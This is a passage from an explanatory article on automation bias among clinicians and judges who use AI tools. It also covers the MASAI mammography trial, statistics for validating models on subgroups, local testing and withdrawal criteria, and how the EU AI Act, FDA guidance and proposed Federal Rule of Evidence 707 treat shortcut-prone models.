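The biased model mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. The explanations should have made the fault obvious, because they highlighted irrelevant areas such as low-density bones, a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice, but the explanations seemed to have no effect on their reliance on the biased model. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2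 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel out the benefit of a useful model. If a share s of predictions were biased, the average change without explanations would be

2.9 × (1 − s) − 11.3 × s

This is zero when s is about 20%. Above that, clinicians would do better with no model, assuming the mix of predictions doesn't change how they react to each kind. A shortcut based on age could easily affect one patient in five on a ward with many people over 80.

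The cases without a model always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with the baseline. Neither explains why accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other.

Explanations may still help people use a good model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations and predictions than with predictions alone. This was an improvement in average accuracy, which can happen even if explanations don't help doctors reject wrong predictions.

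### Physicians with evidence that contradicted the AI

Jabbour's clinicians had to recognise the fault from an X-ray. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians more direct evidence by showing them which patients recovered. They recruited self-described doctors online and, after attention checks, kept 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

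The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Drug equally effective for everyone | Drug useless for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
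| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Share treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |

In both experiments, the physicians generally acted as though the labels were right. They rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. In the second, they also concluded that a useless drug worked.

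In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped make the labels look accurate. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others, so they would have seen about 19 recoveries among the "high sensitivity" patients and 14 among the others. To discover that the labels were wrong, they had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The asthma records described earlier were misleading because doctors had likewise treated the two groups differently. Unequal treatment can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would have recovered, including about 13 of the 19 "low sensitivity" patients whom a typical physician left untreated.

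The physicians knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could have been reasonable in those conditions. The physicians' ratings are harder to defend this way than their treatment decisions, because they had seen for themselves how patients fared.

The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they can't show that people defer to AI more than to other authorities. The same researchers had already found a similar pattern among members of the public. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine specialists in a randomised study followed advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

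### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

Training people to use AI critically may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

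Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, while the others received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the altered ones. Both groups used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether a tool with this many errors is worse than no tool.

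Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Tests of reviewers therefore need to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who overruled everything would catch every error.

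### Experience and time pressure

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
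|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The rating scale measures how suspicious a mammogram looks, so a wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

Doctors did better in a study of skin diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI and several kinds of explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.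 The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu suggests that experienced doctors can check an explanation against what they know, while others treat it as part of the evidence.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI improved participants' overall performance, but automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to bring participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

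### Judges with AI tools

The largest experiment with judges measured how much work they completed, not whether they caught errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, and the gain was 6.3% at the median level of exposure.

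Appeals fell slightly, which is weak evidence that quality did not suffer. But the appeal rate is a poor measure of undetected errors, because a mistake leads to an appeal only if someone notices it and has the means to contest it. The tailored training also shifted judges from asking open-ended legal questions towards improving their own text, where the output is easier to check.

Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that one judge in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, rejected an algorithm's recommendations about cash bail in 30% of cases. This rate doesn't show that the rejected recommendations were wrong, because a judge could reach the same rate by rejecting recommendations at random.

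Trials that show recommendations in only some cases may also underestimate automation bias. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows recommendations more often as more cases include them. If judges behave this way, automation bias will be greater once every case includes a recommendation. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges, finds that AI aids have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. When judges mostly ignore a tool, both its benefit and the harm from automation bias are small.

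### Differences between experiments and real work

Most of these medical experiments used written cases and unfamiliar tools, and mistakes harmed no patients. People might be more careful with real patients. They would also be busier, and time pressure would probably worsen errors from automation bias, according to an editorial about Jabbour's study quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Doctors who use a tool for months may learn its weaknesses, though most of Vinas's physicians did not after 60 patients with immediate feedback.

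Errors were also unusually common. One group in the ChatGPT trial received wrong advice in half of its cases, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. Users of a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases have more reason to trust it and less practice at finding mistakes, so they might miss a larger share of its errors.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gave physicians invented dosing advice in a more realistic setting, a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, which the researchers acknowledge may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, since smaller errors are harder to spot.

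### Which review designs help

#### Deciding before seeing the output

In the dermatology study, lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own diagnosis. Asking people for their diagnosis first should therefore help, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning a correct answer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the doctors became more confident. When the advice was right, accuracy on everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%.

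Recording the first answer also lets a hospital count, once the correct diagnosis is known, how often the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse.

#### Showing uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings in a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

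The researchers tested the two warnings together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it didn't only reflect ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

#### Reading the case independently

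Another option is to combine separate human and machine readings. AuntMinnie's *Study offers strategies for using AI with chest x-rays to detect ARDS* describes a 2023 comparison of four ways to do this, using 414 X-rays from 115 patients who might have a severe form of lung failure. One method used the AI's answer only when the physician was uncertain, and another used the physician's answer only when the AI was uncertain. The latter method improved detection, according to the University of Michigan's *Physician-aided AI improves detection of acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2023).

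This approach works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut may be very confident, as one of the COVID-19 networks described earlier was. Its mistakes would then never reach the physician.

The AI can also act as the second reader. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors judged each X-ray, saw the AI's markings, and then decided whether to order a CT scan. According to the study's full title, the AI redirected the use of CT scans instead of reducing it. But the same doctor made both decisions, so the final one was not independent of the AI.

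A stricter design would have a doctor read every case without seeing the AI's output and send any disagreements with the AI to a third person. This does not rely on the model's confidence, but it saves the doctor little time, and these studies have not compared it directly with the other designs. It would also produce many disagreements where the model was right, since Jabbour's clinicians were wrong in 27% of their judgments without any AI.

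## Deciding whether to deploy, and what regulators require

Reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so a hospital or court has to decide before using a model whether it is safe enough. The argument for demanding more than a good average score has four premises:

1. Average accuracy does not show which rule a model follows.
2. One fault repeats at every site that uses the model.
3. The harm may be irreversible.
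4. The person harmed often cannot see or contest the reason.

Developers of a high-stakes model should have to show that it is robust, meaning that it keeps working when incidental cues change.

### How well the argument holds up

Because of underspecification, accuracy alone can't identify the rule a model uses. That rule matters more as the place of use differs more from the place of testing. A critic could argue that if patients do well wherever hospitals use a model, they have no reason to care that it relies on the scanner. London's comparison with drugs supports this argument, but only while conditions stay the same.

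A model that relies on marks in hospital A's images will do the same for every buyer, but the damage depends on which marks each buyer's images carry. The greater danger is that copies of a model make the same mistakes. If two readers each miss 25% of cancers independently, only about 6% are missed by both, whereas two copies of one model still miss 25%. Human readers are not fully independent either, because the same faint tumours are hard for everyone. One update can repair a fault in every copy, but only if customers install it, and many kept Epic's first sepsis score long after the second came out.

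Whether harm is irreversible depends on the error. A missed tumour may spread before the next screening, and a court cannot give back months spent in custody. A false alarm on a mammogram usually leads to more tests, which are distressing but do less lasting damage. A single accuracy requirement is therefore too crude, and the limits should be tighter for irreversible errors. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason against delaying deployment, because a tumour that the tool would have found may spread in the meantime.

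The last premise matters because appeals and second opinions normally catch some errors afterwards. If people can't tell what went wrong, more of the checking has to happen beforehand. Patients can't see why a radiologist overlooked a shadow either, so AI differs less from a human expert in medicine than in court. A lawyer can question a radiologist under oath, but nobody can cross-examine an AI process, as Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The premise therefore adds a lot to the argument in criminal cases and rather less in medicine.

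Together, the premises justify testing a model but not waiting for a perfect one. The fair comparison is with current practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only 69.9% to 71.7% in the German screening programme, where two people read each mammogram. Radiologists also take shortcuts, such as stopping the search after finding one abnormality. There are too few radiologists as well, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that the shortage makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

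### MASAI: judging an opaque model by what happened to patients

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with support from a deep network called Transpara. In the second group, Transpara sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. An earlier analysis found that this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

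The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in the Lancet, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

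| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's article says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The ratio of the two rates was indeed 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, with "much worse" defined as 20% more interval cancers. An upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The AI group also had fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description.

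The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78%. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* views the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

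These results also give a rough estimate of the effect of delaying deployment. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening for each year it delayed using AI. The trial did not measure deaths, so it has not shown how many of those women would be worse off.

MASAI is good evidence for using an opaque model because it measured what happened to women when radiologists worked with the software, though it didn't show which features the network used. The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it collected no data on race or ethnicity. A network that relied on a mark left in the images by that machine could have done well in the trial and then failed on images from another manufacturer's machine. Training on more than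 200,000 examinations from over ten countries makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In MASAI, that score decided whether a second radiologist read the mammogram. The newer version looks better on this measure, but the trial's results don't automatically apply to it.

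### Turning the argument into acceptance criteria

A hospital can turn these concerns into limits that a model has to meet. The team should write the limits down before seeing any results, because it is tempting to relax one that a promising product has just missed. The limits below are invented examples for a tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia.

| Requirement | Example limit |
|---|---|
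| Comparable to current practice | Sensitivity at most 2 points below that of the hospital's own radiologists, allowing for the margin of error |
| No badly served subgroup | Miss rate below 10% for each scanner, ward and age group, at the upper end of the margin of error |
| Little reliance on known cues | Swapping the side markers moves fewer than 1% of patients across the threshold |
| No diagnosis without evidence | The system rejects at least 99% of blank or mismatched images |
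| Doctors do better with it | Higher accuracy with the tool than without it, in a test that includes wrong outputs |
| Defined conditions of use | A list of approved scanners, patient groups and software versions |

How well a tool must perform to be worth deploying depends on the alternative. A clinic with no radiologist at night might reasonably accept a tool that a large hospital would reject. A model that fails for one subgroup could still help other patients, but the hospital then needs a reliable way to send patients in that subgroup to a doctor.

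A court should instead ask whether a risk score beats a rule based only on age and previous convictions, whether the defendant can see every input and its weight, and what the label leaves out.

### Why 300 perfect cases prove less than they seem to

Subgroup limits are the hardest to check, because they need so many patients. Suppose a model makes no errors in n cases. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

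(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p is about 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would have a 4.9% chance of making no errors in 300 cases, so a perfect record does not rule out an error rate just below 1%. In general, p is approximately 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future patients, so 300 images from hospital A provide little evidence about the error rate at hospital C.

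A miss rate is calculated only from patients who have the disease. Fewer than 1% of the women in the MASAI trial had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years, so a study would need to screen about 38,000 women to include 300 cancers. To include 300 cancers from a group that makes up 5% of the population, it would need to screen about 760,000 women in total.

This problem affects even very large studies. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The first-named researchers worked mostly for Google or the hospitals involved, so independent replication would be useful. They required the system to be no more than 5 percentage points worse than the first human reader, allowing for the margin of error.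 The system failed this test for sensitivity in two subgroups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points worse, which would fit a single extra missed cancer among 21. Among women in one group defined by deprivation, it was 7 points better, but the margin of error was too wide for it to pass.

A model can fail such a test because it performs worse for that group or because the group is too small to tell, and the hospital has to say which it thinks is true. Pooling data from several hospitals helps, as long as the analysis still separates the sites. Paired images of the same patient make it possible to detect the effect of a particular cue with fewer patients, because each patient is compared with themselves. If neither approach is enough, the hospital has to restrict the tool's use, or openly accept the uncertainty and collect the missing data after release.

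### Testing locally before switching the model on

In a silent test, the model runs on a hospital's current patients but staff don't see its output. Kelly and colleagues ran one in 2023 with 9,266 cases at 12 screening sites in London. They had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016.

At one service, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall for further checks, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not have noticed that the original threshold no longer worked.

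Equipment may have contributed. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an earlier model from the same manufacturer. The two machines may have served different women, so this difference doesn't prove that the system relied on a shortcut, but it is a good reason to repeat the silent test whenever a hospital buys new scanners.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

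Some performance figures are available within days of release, but others take years. Among 500 women, a recall rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a jump to 11% would show up in a single busy week. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. Kelly and colleagues' silent test included only 73 cancers found at screening, few enough that a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Interval cancers take even longer to appear. The researchers also saw large weekly swings in both human and AI results, which make gradual decline hard to spot.

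A stable recall rate can hide a shortcut, because the model may be flagging the wrong people in the right numbers. A hospital should therefore also:

- compare the scores from each scanner and department;
- have doctors read a random sample of the images that the model called normal, without seeing its output;
- rerun the same set of paired images after every software update;
- trace serious errors back to the image, to see whether a known cue was present.

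The purchase agreement should state the conditions for switching the model off. These might include a recall rate outside the agreed range for two weeks, an update that nobody has retested, or a serious missed case that the team can reproduce by changing an irrelevant cue. In the last case, the model should be paused immediately because the same fault could be affecting other patients.

An organisation can withdraw a model only if it has another way to do the work. A screening service that has used AI to halve its reading staff can't immediately restore double reading. Kelly and colleagues note that services need to keep a human second reader available anyway, because the system can't process every case. After a withdrawal, a hospital should recheck patients whom the model may have wrongly cleared, and a court should identify the people the model has already scored.

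### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and police tools. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces them from the official text. Four articles bear directly on shortcuts:

- Article 10 requires suitable training, validation and test data. Developers have to examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
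- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system about its accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and override it. It specifically mentions automation bias.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. National Law Review lists law enforcement tools in the first category and medical devices in the second. Existing EU rules on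 medical devices still apply.

The Act might not have caught the model that recognised hospitals A and B. Article 10 requires the developer to examine the data for possible biases, and an audit would quickly have found the difference between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. But the article doesn't prescribe an audit method or a test at a hospital that supplied no training data, so a developer could check age and sex, find no problem and miss the difference between hospitals. Article 15 sets no numerical limit, so much depends on how technical standards define "appropriate" and how assessors interpret it. The instructions required by Article 13 would help a careful buyer see that the data came from only two hospitals, but they wouldn't help the patient directly because they go to the hospital.

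### FDA rules and guidance

In the United States, much medical AI is legally a medical device. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) explains that most commercial systems in that field reached clinics through the FDA's 510(k) or De Novo routes, or similar ones abroad. In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

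US law doesn't count some software that advises doctors as a medical device if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A model that analyses X-rays can't qualify, but software that works from a patient's records might, and the FDA would then not review it before sale. The independent review condition assumes that doctors will do the review, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

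The FDA document most relevant to the shortcut problem is the January 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that developers describe their data, keep test data independent of training data, report results for subgroups and plan for monitoring. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. A separate final guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer sets out future changes to a model and how it will test them. Such a plan suits cases like the two Transpara versions, where an update changes which patients get a second reader.

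An FDA reviewer who followed the draft would probably have caught the two-hospital shortcut if the independent test data had come from hospitals with different marks or a different mix of patients.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

US federal courts screen expert witnesses under Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods that have been reliably applied. The rule also covers any AI the expert relies on. It doesn't clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program, to use Furman's example. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

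The judiciary's evidence committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some critics feared the draft would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, or that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. Others thought it too narrow because it would not help when a party denies having used AI. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and others wanted a rule soon because they were already seeing AI evidence used without experts in criminal cases.

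The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Under an accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. If nobody can explain how the system works, the judge should usually exclude its output, unless validation studies and an expert's account of its training show that the system rarely errs.

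No court applies any of this yet. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a hearing on 15 October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

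There is also disagreement about which rule should govern AI evidence. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks existing rules mostly suffice. He accepts that they leave a gap for non-expert witnesses, since no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In his title, Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution", but the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI.

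The revised draft addresses hospital-specific shortcuts most directly. Suppose a patient sues a doctor at a third hospital for missing pneumonia and offers the two-hospital model's reading of the X-ray as evidence. A judge who followed the note would ask whether anyone had validated the model on X-rays like this one, and should exclude the reading if the only tests used images from hospitals A and B. That would protect the doctor from bad evidence, but it wouldn't help patients the model had already misdiagnosed. The Federal Rules of Evidence also generally don't apply to sentencing, bail or arrest warrants, where courts and police have used many of the risk scores and face searches described earlier.
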